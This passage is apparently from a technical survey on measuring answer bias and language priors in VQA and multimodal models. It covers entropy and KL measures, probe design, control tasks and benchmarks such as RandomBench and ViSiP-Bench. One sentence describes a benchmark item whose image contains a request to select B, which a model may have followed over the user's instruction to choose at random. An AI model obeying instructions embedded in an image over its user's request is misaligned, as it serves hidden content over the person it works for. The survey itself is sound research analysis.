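Compressing features can also concentrate a model's answers, even when every answer is equally common in the data. Kang and Guo studied CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of written class names. In their tests on corrupted images from ten equally common classes, one type of noise raised the average similarity between the features of different images from 0.79 to 0.92. Kang and Guo prove that when image features bunch together tightly enough, every image gets the same top class, the one whose name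 lies closest to the image features' shared direction.

The problem then got worse when an existing method adapted the model by making it more confident. On the corruptions where the model's predictions collapsed, it assigned an average of 80% of the images to a single class. The classes were equally common in the test data, so the collapse came from the geometry of the features and the adaptation method.

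This matters for bias representations because many methods compress them on purpose. Unlike CLIP's fixed class names, a probe can learn larger weights to magnify small differences between features, but it can't recover differences that compression has removed.

### Identifying the training prior

Reversing the frequencies in the color example makes 10% of answers "white", 20% "blue", 30% "red" and 40% "green". As in the tennis and skiing example, the entropy stays the same, at 1.846 bits, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.658 bits.

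Suppose a test set has the reversed distribution, as in a small version of VQA-CP, and objects of a given color have the same features as before. Statisticians call this label shift. The next table compares both distributions with the average predictions that the four probes make on the test set without retraining.

| What the features reveal | Test accuracy | Top-answer entropy | KL divergence from training distribution | KL divergence from test distribution |
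|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.658 |
| Whether the object is red | 40% | 0.881 | 0.041 | 0.544 |
| White or blue versus red or green | 40% | 0.881 | 0.489 | 0.167 |
| The exact color | 100% | 1.846 | 0.658 | 0 |

The two probes in the middle have the same accuracy and the same top-answer entropy, but their answers follow different distributions. The probe that can only recognize red predicts "white" for everything else, so its average prediction stays close to the training distribution. The other probe detects that most test objects are red or green, and its average prediction moves most of the way to the test distribution. We need both KL columns to see this, because a probe's predictions can also move away from the training distribution without getting closer to the right answers.

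Such a comparison is fair only if accuracy matches. When features are weak, a probe's predictions move toward the answer frequencies in its training data, so a bias representation with 25% accuracy will usually look closer to those frequencies than a main representation with 60%. One solution is to add noise to the better features until the same probe is equally accurate on both. Any remaining difference then reflects which information the features contain, not just how much.

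The comparison should also be made separately for each question type. In the table, the probe on empty features matches the training distribution perfectly. With several question types, however, it would predict the same average distribution for "what color" and "what sport" questions, so it could not match each type's prior. A probe that does match each type's prior must be using information about the question type from the features.

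A match by question type shows that the probe's answers follow the training prior, but not that the features store that prior, because the probe, like the TE-D head, may have learned the answer frequencies from its labels. Retraining the probe on color questions with reversed answer frequencies would make its average predictions on those questions follow the new frequencies, whichever features it used.

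KL divergence can be infinite on VQA-CP. D(p‖q) is infinite if p gives some probability to an answer that never occurs in q, and VQA-CP puts each combination of question type and answer in only one of its two sets. Adding up the absolute differences between the two distributions, as Dong and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

The KL divergence from the uniform distribution, on which Patil and colleagues based their sufficiency score, can't replace this comparison. Since the uniform probability 1/K is the same for every answer, the divergence equals log₂ K − H(p) and gives no information beyond entropy. For example, the color distribution and its reverse are equally far from uniform. The divergence also depends on the length of the answer list. The color distribution is 0.154 bits from uniform with four possible answers, but the same predictions would be 9.77 bits from uniform with 3,129.

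### Entropy estimated from few questions

Entropy computed from a sample tends to be too low. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, give the standard explanation. Observed frequencies are correct on average but vary from sample to sample. Because entropy is a concave function, this variation lowers its average value. When the sample is large, the shortfall is about

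(r − 1)/(2n) nats,

where r is the number of possible categories and n is the sample size. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

For a question type with 50 possible top answers, the top-answer entropy will be too low by about 0.18 bits on average with 200 test questions and about 0.02 bits with 2,000. This shortfall can make rare question types look more biased than common ones. It can also make a probe's answers to a few hundred test questions look more concentrated than the answers in a large training set.

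The shortfall also grows with the number of categories, so using the same number of questions for two representations doesn't fully solve the problem. In a simulation by Farnia and colleagues with up to 20,000 samples, the shortfall was larger for distributions with more categories. If one probe uses ten answers and another uses a hundred, the second probe's entropy will be underestimated by more. This narrows the measured difference between them, so it would not by itself make the first probe's answers look more concentrated.

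Average-probability entropy is less sensitive to sample size when the predictions are similar. If a probe makes the same prediction for every question, one question is enough to compute it. Mean per-question entropy doesn't have this sample-size bias because it is a simple average over questions.

The usual correction, Miller–Madow, estimates the shortfall from the number of categories that appeared in the sample and adds it back. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the version for a known number of categories. The correction can be large in studies of language models, where researchers often estimate entropy from a few answers to the same question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the uncorrected estimate was too low at the sample sizes people use. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used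 five samples at each step of a model's reasoning. With five samples, the correction is 0.1 nats if two different answers appear and 0.4 nats if all five differ.

Corrections to entropy estimates work best when samples far outnumber categories, which is when they are least needed. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested several corrections on estimates of mutual information, which is calculated from entropies. The Miller–Madow correction changed the estimate by an average of 0.11 bits when samples far outnumbered categories, and by an average of 3.7 bits when they didn't. In the second case it produced values as low as −3.2, although mutual information can't be negative. Other corrections failed without producing such obviously impossible values.

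A quick check is to count the answers that appear exactly once. As *SENECA* (2026) explains, their share of the sample estimates the total probability of the answers that have not appeared. If a tenth of a probe's top answers appear only once, the sample is missing answers that hold roughly a tenth of the probability, and the entropy is not reliable. VQA is prone to this problem because a few answers are very common and thousands are rare.

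### When low entropy supports a claim of bias

Low top-answer entropy is evidence of bias when weak features cannot explain it. The evidence is strongest when the same kind of probe is trained on two representations, with the same labels and enough test questions, and both probes are equally accurate but one gives far less varied answers.

Suppose two probes are both 70% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The first makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, so it predicts "yes" half the time and its top-answer entropy is 1 bit. The second errs only by predicting "yes" when the answer is "no", so it predicts "yes" for 80% of the questions and its entropy is 0.722 bits. Because the labels and accuracy are the same, the difference must come from the features, as long as it persists when the researcher retrains the probes from different random starting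 points. If "yes" was also the more common training answer for these question types, the second probe's skew toward "yes" matches the training prior.

Retraining matters because the training procedure can also skew the predicted answers. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent gives weakly predictive features too much weight when training examples are scarce. If more of these features point to one class than to the other, the classifier overpredicts that class, even when the two are equally common. The effect shrinks as the training set grows, so a probe trained on a few hundred questions is more likely to favor one answer because of the training procedure than a probe trained on hundreds of thousands.

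Low per-question entropy can be stronger evidence when the probe is also wrong. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest are green, and the features show only that a question asks about a banana's color. The probe gives "yellow" a probability of 95%, and its per-question entropy is 0.29 bits. On new data from the same source, its loss is also about 0.29 bits. On a test set where 95% of the bananas are green, the per-question entropy stays the same, but accuracy falls to 5% and the loss rises to 4.11 bits.

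In the four-color example, a probe on features that contain no information has a per-question entropy of 1.846 bits because its predictions are uncertain for every question. The banana probe's predictions are confident, which is justified on the training distribution but not on the test set. An overfitted probe can also make confident, wrong predictions, but its loss would already exceed its per-question entropy on new data from the training distribution. If the loss exceeds the entropy only when the answer frequencies change, the features contain dataset bias, meaning a regularity that holds in the training data but not in the test set.

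## Studies that read bias from the distribution of a model's answers

A trained model produces answers, so researchers can examine their distribution without training a probe. The three entropies apply to a model's answers in the same way as to a probe's. But concentrated answers are evidence of bias only when compared with a reference distribution, the one an unbiased model's answers would have. If the correct answer to 90% of a test set's questions is "yes", a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time may not be biased.

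### Early uses of entropy

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, used entropy to train a VQA model. They attached a question-only branch to the model's question features. The branch learned to answer from those features, while the question encoder, the part of the model that produces them, learned to make the branch fail. A second training term was the difference of entropies,

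(1/N) Σ_i [H(f_Q(q_i)) − H(f(v_i, q_i))],

where q_i and v_i are the features of question i and its image, f_Q is the branch's prediction, and f is the full model's. Both are per-question entropies. Training tries to increase the difference, so that predictions are uncertain from the question alone and confident once the image is available.

If the branch's prediction equals the full model's average prediction for the question over all the images that might accompany it, the difference in entropy between the branch and the full model is the information that the image adds about the answer. Training does not ensure that the two predictions are equal, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the full model is certain of "yes" for half the images and certain of "no" for the rest. Its average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the image adds 1 bit of information. If the weakened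 branch spreads its prediction evenly over eight answers, the difference is 3 bits, although the image still adds only 1.

Using both terms raised the accuracy of Stacked Attention Networks on the VQA-CP v2 test set from 24.96% to 33.29%, while the difference of entropies alone raised it to only 25.75%. For UpDn, a stronger model that works from objects detected in the image, overall accuracy rose from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its accuracy rose 23 points on yes/no questions but fell almost 11 points on "other" questions.

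The branch's accuracy on training questions was 13.85%, compared with 24.84% for a similar classifier trained on the unmodified model's question features. The gap probably overstates how much answer information the training removed, because the encoder was being trained against the branch while the branch learned. A new classifier trained on the final features might be more accurate.

*Which visual questions are difficult to answer?* by Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020) uses entropy differently, as an indicator of how hard a question is. They trained three versions of Pythia, a VQA model with 3,129 possible answers, giving one only the image, one only the question, and one both. For each of the 214,354 validation questions in VQA v2, they computed the entropy of each version's predicted answers. They then grouped the questions into ten clusters by the similarity of their three entropies.

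The combined model was 86% accurate in the cluster where its mean entropy was lowest, at 0.20 nats, and 9% accurate where its entropy was highest, at 3.79 nats. Eight other models showed a similar decline in accuracy. The image clearly mattered in one cluster, where mean entropy fell from 4.09 nats with the question alone to 0.63 with the image added, and accuracy rose from 16% to 68%.

Terao and colleagues treat a cluster as answerable from the question alone if its mean question-only entropy is below 1 nat. The two clusters that qualify contain 99% of the yes/no questions. But if a model considers only "yes" and "no", its entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so a question falls below the threshold even when its wording gives no hint of the answer. The mean in these clusters is about 0.6 nats, the entropy of a 71% to 29% split between two answers. Adding the image raised accuracy from 70% to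 86% in one cluster and from 67% to 83% in the other. Low question-only entropy mostly shows that these questions have few plausible answers.

Disagreement among people about the answer is a natural reference for per-question entropy. The entropy of the ten workers' answers averages 0.30 nats in the easiest cluster and 1.34 nats in the hardest. The combined model's entropy in the hardest cluster is 3.79 nats, far more than the disagreement among people would justify. The link between entropy and accuracy could be weaker on VQA-CP, where a model can be confident because of a prior that no longer holds.

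Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for high entropy in a model's predicted answers. They studied language models that classify a text after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, and found that the order of the examples could make performance excellent or random. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with a smaller version. Most of the orders that failed made the model strongly favor one label.

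Lu and colleagues proposed two scores for choosing an order without labeled test data. GlobalE is the entropy of the models' top answers, and LocalE is the mean entropy per question. The models generated the inputs for both scores. In most experiments, they ranked 24 orders and kept the four with the highest scores. Across eleven classification datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms with GlobalE and 9.6% with LocalE.

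Choosing the prompt orders with the highest GlobalE treats an even spread of labels as the reference, which suits the eight balanced datasets better than the other three. Averaged over the six models in the main results, GlobalE added 8.4 percentage points on SST-2, a balanced set of film reviews, and 1.6 points on CB, where one of the three labels accounts for 52% of the examples. But it added 5.6 points on the unbalanced SST-5 and only 1.8 on the balanced RTE, which the smaller models could hardly do at all. A moderately wrong reference may do little harm because the failing orders produce labels much more skewed than those in the data.

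Neither score can distinguish a good order from one that produces chance accuracy. If the model gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of one half each for every review, LocalE is at its maximum but accuracy is at chance.

### Answer histograms and VQA-CP's reversed answers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the models' answers to questions such as "What color is the fire hydrant?" beside the training and test distributions. The answers from Stacked Attention Networks were closer to the training distribution than those from the regularized version, though neither model matched the test distribution.

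Si, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering*, made the same comparison for three models: ordinary UpDn, UpDn trained with LMH, and a model that combined LMH with their own method, MMBS. LMH is a debiasing method that reduces the influence of examples that a bias model can answer. MMBS trains the model to produce similar features for a question and an altered copy, in which the words are shuffled or the opening words that mark the question type are removed.

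On VQA-CP v2, UpDn tended to give the most frequent training answers. LMH reduced this tendency, and adding MMBS brought the answers closest to the test distribution. Overall accuracy was 39.74% for UpDn, 52.01% for LMH, and 56.44% for LMH with MMBS.

LMH made the opposite error on VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies. It gave "2" and "1", the most common training answers to "how many" questions, much too rarely. Si and colleagues attribute this to the method's weaker training signal from biased examples. LMH scored 37.63% on number questions, compared with 42.14% for UpDn, and adding MMBS raised LMH's score to 40.34%.

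Entropy alone could make overly varied answers look like an improvement. Suppose the correct answers to a set of counting questions are "2" for 40%, "1" for 30%, "3" for 20% and "4" for 10%. A model that gives each of these four answers equally often has a top-answer entropy of 2 bits, compared with 1.846 for the correct answers. Measured against the test set's answer frequencies, this excess variety counts as an error.

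A model can give "yes" and "no" in the right proportions and still assign them to the wrong questions, so a matching histogram doesn't show that the individual answers are right. For "Is the" questions on VQA v2, all three models gave a balanced mix of answers, much like the test set. Yet LMH's accuracy was 65.06%, compared with 81.18% for UpDn, though these figures cover all yes/no questions and "Is the" is only one of many types.

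Because VQA-CP roughly reverses the training frequencies, matching the answer distribution of its test set is also weak evidence that a model uses the image. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues exploited this reversal by discarding an ordinary UpDn model's top answer to every question and using its second choice. Accuracy on yes/no questions in the VQA-CP test set rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, and accuracy on number questions rose from 12.18% to 27.63%. On questions held out from the training set, overall accuracy fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

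A training method can have an effect similar to artificially discarding the top answer. Teney and colleagues also paired questions with random images and penalized the model for favoring the correct answer. At the setting with the best test score, this raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test set from 38.82% to 55.37% but lowered accuracy on the held-out training questions from 64.73% to 54.24%. The usual check on ordinary data nearly hides this drop because researchers first retrain the model on VQA v2, where the method lowered accuracy only from 59.93% to 57.24%. VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so a method that avoids common answers has less skew to reverse.

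Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training questions and the test set, and concentrating on "other" questions, which are harder to guess. Studies that use answer histograms should do the same. A model that answers from the image should match the training frequencies on the held-out questions and the reversed frequencies on the test set. A model that stores the prior will match only on the held-out questions, and a model that has learned to avoid the prior may match only on the test set.

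### RandomBench: a uniform reference by design

In VQA, researchers have to estimate the reference distribution from labeled questions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking models to choose at random. Their benchmark, RandomBench, has 200 items, half text only and half with an image. Typical tasks are tossing a coin, picking a direction, or picking one of several identical pictures. A model told to pick at random from K equally good options should choose each with probability 1/K, so low entropy is a direct sign of failure.

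They put every item to seven models 50 times each, with the sampling temperature at 1 and explicit reasoning turned off. The histogram of those 50 answers gives the share P(k) of each option k. Three indices summarize it:

- The Randomness Index (RI) is H(P)/ln K, the entropy as a share of its maximum. It is 1 for an even spread and 0 if the model always picks the same option.
- The Bias Intensity Index (BII) is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, in nats. For a single item it equals (1 − RI) ln K.
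- The Bias Consistency Index (BCI) is the share of the most frequent option minus 1/K.

These are the average results with English prompts.

| Model | RI, images | BII, images | BCI, images | RI, text | BII, text | BCI, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.068 | 1.262 | 0.709 | 0.111 | 1.025 | 0.572 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.270 | 0.982 | 0.568 | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.338 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.283 | 0.962 | 0.572 | 0.492 | 0.671 | 0.390 |
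| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.462 | 0.730 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.357 | 0.245 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.583 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.614 | 0.447 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.673 | 0.445 | 0.322 | 0.784 | 0.354 | 0.252 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.682 | 0.429 | 0.351 | 0.778 | 0.356 | 0.231 |

Sampling error cannot explain these scores. Fifty fair choices rarely split evenly, but the small-sample correction still puts the expected RI of a fair chooser at about 0.99 with two options and 0.98 with four. Every model scored well below that, and every model scored lower on images than on text.

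The preferred option often depended on the language of the prompt. GPT 5.1 chose heads in 84% of coin tosses in English and 54% in Chinese. Kimi K2.5's average RI on text items fell from 0.784 in English to 0.179 in Chinese. The skew persisted when Zheng and colleagues replaced the option labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags, so it was not just a preference for certain letters.

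A uniform reference doesn't suit every item. One item shows a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and the instruction "Name the animal you see". With English prompts, six of the seven models answered "Dog" all 50 times, which gives an RI of zero, but a model that correctly answered "Cat" every time would also score zero. Another item asks for a random choice among four buttons, while the image contains a request to select B. Choosing B may mean that the model followed the request in the image over the instruction to choose at random.

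The largest item has a different problem. It asks for a random four-digit PIN, so there are 10,000 options. Fifty different PINs would give the highest possible entropy, ln 50 or 3.91 nats, and dividing by ln 10,000 gives an RI of 0.42. Yet the paper reports 0.99 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The stated formula cannot produce that figure, though a different normalization, such as dividing by ln 50, could.

Zheng and colleagues also report that models with higher ratings on a public leaderboard tend to have lower RI, and they suggest that optimizing models to follow instructions and be consistent makes their preferences more rigid. Seven models that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish this. Zheng and colleagues attribute the preferences to how often words occur in the training data and to excessive alignment training. But they had access only to the models' outputs, and outputs alone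 don't show why the models' choices are uneven.

### Skewed classes in medical images

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) studied entropy minimization on medical images. This method adapts a trained classifier to new, unlabeled images by lowering the entropy of its prediction for each image. The models became more confident, while the distribution of their answers sometimes improved and sometimes collapsed. The same kind of adaptation worsened the collapse of CLIP's predictions in Kang and Guo's experiments.

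Nielen and colleagues started with a classifier that had learned to detect tumors in breast tissue from one hospital's images, and adapted it to images from other hospitals. They also adapted a second classifier to corrupted everyday photographs. They compared the predicted share of each class with its true share, known from the labels.

| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
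|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs with fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation pushed the classifier toward confident predictions at both hospitals, but the entropy of its top answers rose from 0.95 to nearly 1 bit at hospital 4 and fell from 0.61 bits to zero at hospital 5. The true classes have an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, so adaptation improved the answer distribution at hospital 4 and collapsed it to a single class at hospital 5. Per-image entropy could not have distinguished these outcomes, because predictions became more confident in both cases.

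They attribute the skew to a new scanner or staining method that moves the features of some tumor images to the "normal" side of a fixed decision boundary. Adaptation then pulls nearby images further to the same side. The skew therefore need not reflect how often each answer appears in the training data. Geysers are rare in the test photographs, and Nielen and colleagues suggest that the classifier favored that label because fog looks like the steam around a geyser.

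The remedy divides each image's entropy by K times the predicted share of its class, so that no class dominates the adaptation. It raised average balanced accuracy on the breast tissue data from 87.4% to 96.5%, compared with 87.9% for standard entropy minimization. The method assumes that all classes are equally common, which is nearly true of this data. When the photographs arrived in long runs of the same class, one version of the method, tested with another classifier, fell from 64.4% to 42.2% accuracy, while standard entropy minimization stayed at about 52%. Updating the estimated class shares more slowly reduced the drop, but accuracy was still only 56.2%, compared with 64.9% in the usual order.

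### ViSiP-Bench: asking the question without the image

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's language prior by withholding the image. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 four-option multiple-choice questions about images of rare but real situations, such as a magic trick in which water appears to flow upward. The answer that common sense suggests is wrong, and the image shows the right one.

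Each model first answers from the question and options alone. Call this answer a_B, for "blank". The model then answers the same question with the image, giving a_V. The correct answer is a*. The main score is the Prior Adherence Rate (PAR), the share of questions on which the model keeps its blank answer after receiving the image, counting only those with a wrong blank answer:

PAR = (number of questions with a_V = a_B and a_B ≠ a*) / (number with a_B ≠ a*).

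A second score, filtered accuracy, is the share of the same questions that the model gets right with the image. The reference is the model's own blank answer, which matters because models have different priors. Ma and colleagues found that the blank answers of six models agreed less than 80% of the time. They also found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in earlier benchmarks of this kind without the image.

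The blank answers on ViSiP-Bench appear to reflect common sense and not just a habit such as choosing the first option. Random guessing would get about 1,125 of the 4,500 right, but the 24 tested models got between 22 and 381 right, so something in the options' content steered them away from the correct one.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest PAR, 26.01%, and a filtered accuracy of 69.94%. The two scores cover the same questions, so it gave some other wrong answer only about 4% of the time. About 87% of its mistakes repeated the blank answer, compared with the third expected if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options. For the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, PAR was 72.11%, and 92% of mistakes repeated the blank answer. PAR needs to be read alongside accuracy because a model that guessed at random among the four options would have a PAR of about 25%.

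Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably rely less on their priors, but their overall results mostly suggest that reliance falls with size. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, PAR falls at every step in size, from 63.18% with 3 billion parameters to 37.03% with 72 billion. In InternVL3, it falls from 62.77% to 36.80%, then levels off between 38 and 78 billion parameters. Their conclusion fits better with the results for some question categories, where larger models had no consistent advantage.

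For models with accessible probabilities, they also measured how much the image changes the log-odds of the correct answer. The score, called Visual Information Gain, is

VIG = ln[p_V(a*) / (1 − p_V(a*))] − ln[p_B(a*) / (1 − p_B(a*))],

where p_B and p_V are the probabilities without and with the image. They add a tiny constant to each numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer's probability rises from 1% to 40%, VIG is about 4.2 nats, even if the model still chooses the wrong option. PAR would miss this change. In larger models, more questions had a high VIG, but the share with a low VIG did not shrink accordingly.

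Training can also change the blank answers, which complicates comparisons before and after debiasing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one training method lowered PAR from 42.67% to 32.05%, but the number of questions the model got right without the image rose from 147 to 385, so part of the change was in the prior itself. Ma and colleagues' proposed method, fine-tuning on written descriptions of rare situations, lowered PAR less, to 35.09%, and left the count nearly unchanged at 154. Asking the model to reason step by step raised PAR to 47.71%.

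Withholding the image helps distinguish errors that entropy cannot. Suppose two models are equally confident in their wrong answers, so their per-question entropies are the same. If one repeats the answers it gave without the image and the other misreads the image, their PARs are 100% and 0%. Top-answer entropy can mislead even more on a multiple-choice test. If the common-sense answer is A, B, C and D equally often, a model that ignores every image and always follows its prior will choose each letter equally often. Its top-answer entropy will then be 2 bits, the highest possible value.

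PAR compares only the model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether the prior matches the answer frequencies of any training set. For a VQA model trained on a known dataset, researchers could test this by comparing the model's blank answers with p(a|t) for each question type. Even a close match wouldn't show which internal features carry the prior, because that requires measurements inside the model.

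## When probe accuracy says something about the representation

A probe's score depends on its training labels as well as on the features. For example, features could record only the question type, as a list of 65 numbers with a 1 for the type and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in them refers to tennis, but a probe trained on them with the original VQA answers will learn to answer "tennis" to questions that begin "What sport is".

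Testing on new questions can detect a probe that has memorized the answers to individual questions, but not one that has learned the usual answer for each question type, because the same types come up again in the test data. Such a probe gets the question type from the features and learns from the labels which answer usually goes with it. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

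*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) deals with the same problem in language research. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can score well by identifying each word and outputting its usual part of speech.

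To measure this ability, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task. Each distinct word v gets a random tag C(v), drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag whatever the context. The probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

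| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

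In VQA the question type corresponds to the word, but simply assigning each question type one random answer would give a misleading result. A probe on features that record only the type would score 100% on this control task. On the real task it would score about 38%, like the baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type, so its selectivity would be about −62. The control task is easier because each type has a single correct answer, while real answers vary. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to the original control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task.

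A better control for VQA shuffles the real answers among questions of the same type. This preserves p(a|t) exactly and breaks only the link between an answer and its own question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control in a study of patching, which inserts an internal state from one run of a model into another. Its probes predict whether patching will succeed with a given state from a chain of reasoning. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gap was 0.284 for one model and 0.263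 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

If a probe on a bias representation did no better with the real labels than with labels shuffled within question types, that would mean it had detected nothing beyond the question type. This result is expected if the features hold only the answer prior, and it isn't a fault in the probe.

Another weakness of control tasks is that the score depends on the features as well as the probe. A probe can memorize a tag for each word only if the features let it tell the words apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the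 paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

### Why a perfect probe describes the data

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with Hewitt and Liang about what makes a good probe. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. For an answer A and features Z,

I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A|Z) is the entropy of the answer that remains once the features are known. Nobody can compute H(A|Z) directly, but a probe q gives an upper limit. Its average loss on new data from the same distribution is

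H_q(A|Z) = H(A|Z) + E[D(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))],

where the last term is the average KL divergence between the true answer probabilities and the probe's. That term is never negative, so H(A) − H_q(A|Z) is never more than the true mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, and Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best one available, however complex.

A model computes its features Z from its input X, and processing cannot add information about the answer A, so I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X). If no two inputs have the same features, the two quantities are equal, and a strong enough probe could work out the input from the features and then compute anything it could have computed from the original question and image. Its score would describe how predictable the answers are, and would be the same for a biased representation and an unbiased one.

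Compressing the features doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because in exact arithmetic even a single number could take a different value for every input. Compressed features lose information only when noise or limited precision makes different inputs indistinguishable.

Real probes fall well short of this ideal because they have limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues compared features from BERT, a language model whose features depend on context, with fixed word vectors. In theory, BERT's features should be at least as informative about parts of speech, but in six of eleven languages the probes extracted no more information from them than from the fixed vectors. In Turkish, the estimate was 0.13 bits lower for BERT. Comparisons between real probes can still be useful because the differences partly reflect how easy the information is to extract.

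Pimentel and colleagues also propose measuring how much information features add to a simpler baseline, which they call the gain. The natural baseline for an answer prior is the question type t. Compression may have removed some information about the type, so the probe should receive the type alongside the features:

gain = I(A; Z | t) = H(A|t) − H(A|Z, t).

Researchers can estimate the first term from answer counts, without a probe. In the four-color example, H(A|t) is 1.846 bits. If a probe that receives the question type and the bias features has a loss of 1.6 bits on new questions, the features add at least 0.246 bits of information about individual questions. If its loss stays at 1.846 bits, the features have not improved its predictions beyond what the question type allows.

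### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easy the information is to extract. They imagine a sender who has the features and labels of n examples and a receiver who has only the features. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The easier the labels are to learn from the features, the fewer bits the sender needs.

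In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Neither side has a trained probe at the start, so the first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total is

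L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | z_{t_i+1}, …, z_{t_{i+1}}),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, y stands for the labels and z for the features. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. A probe that needs many examples pays for it in the early blocks, even if it ends up accurate.

Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the control tags, while the description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word features below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the description length was still greater for the control tags, at 302 kilobits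 against 173. Description length also changed less than accuracy did when Voita and Titov varied the size of the probe.

For VQA, the probe's description length should be compared with the description length of the answers given the question type alone. Voita and Titov report how many times shorter the message is than under a uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely. With 3,129 possible answers, a uniform code needs 11.6 bits per question. A probe on features that carry no information would easily beat that by learning that "yes" and "no" are common.

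If the bias features give a shorter message than the question type does, the loss on the final block helps explain why. A lower final loss means the features carry more information about the answers. If the final losses are equal, the difference came from the early blocks, so the probe learned the same prior from fewer examples. Faster learning could happen if the features group question types by the answers they tend to have, and it would be the best evidence from a probe that the features encode some of the prior. Question types with similar wording also tend to have similar answers, though, so the comparison should include features from a language model that was never trained on VQA answers.

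### Accurate probes that rely on correlated features

Selectivity and description length don't identify which information a probe uses. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied what information probes use to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, from the features of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing the object.

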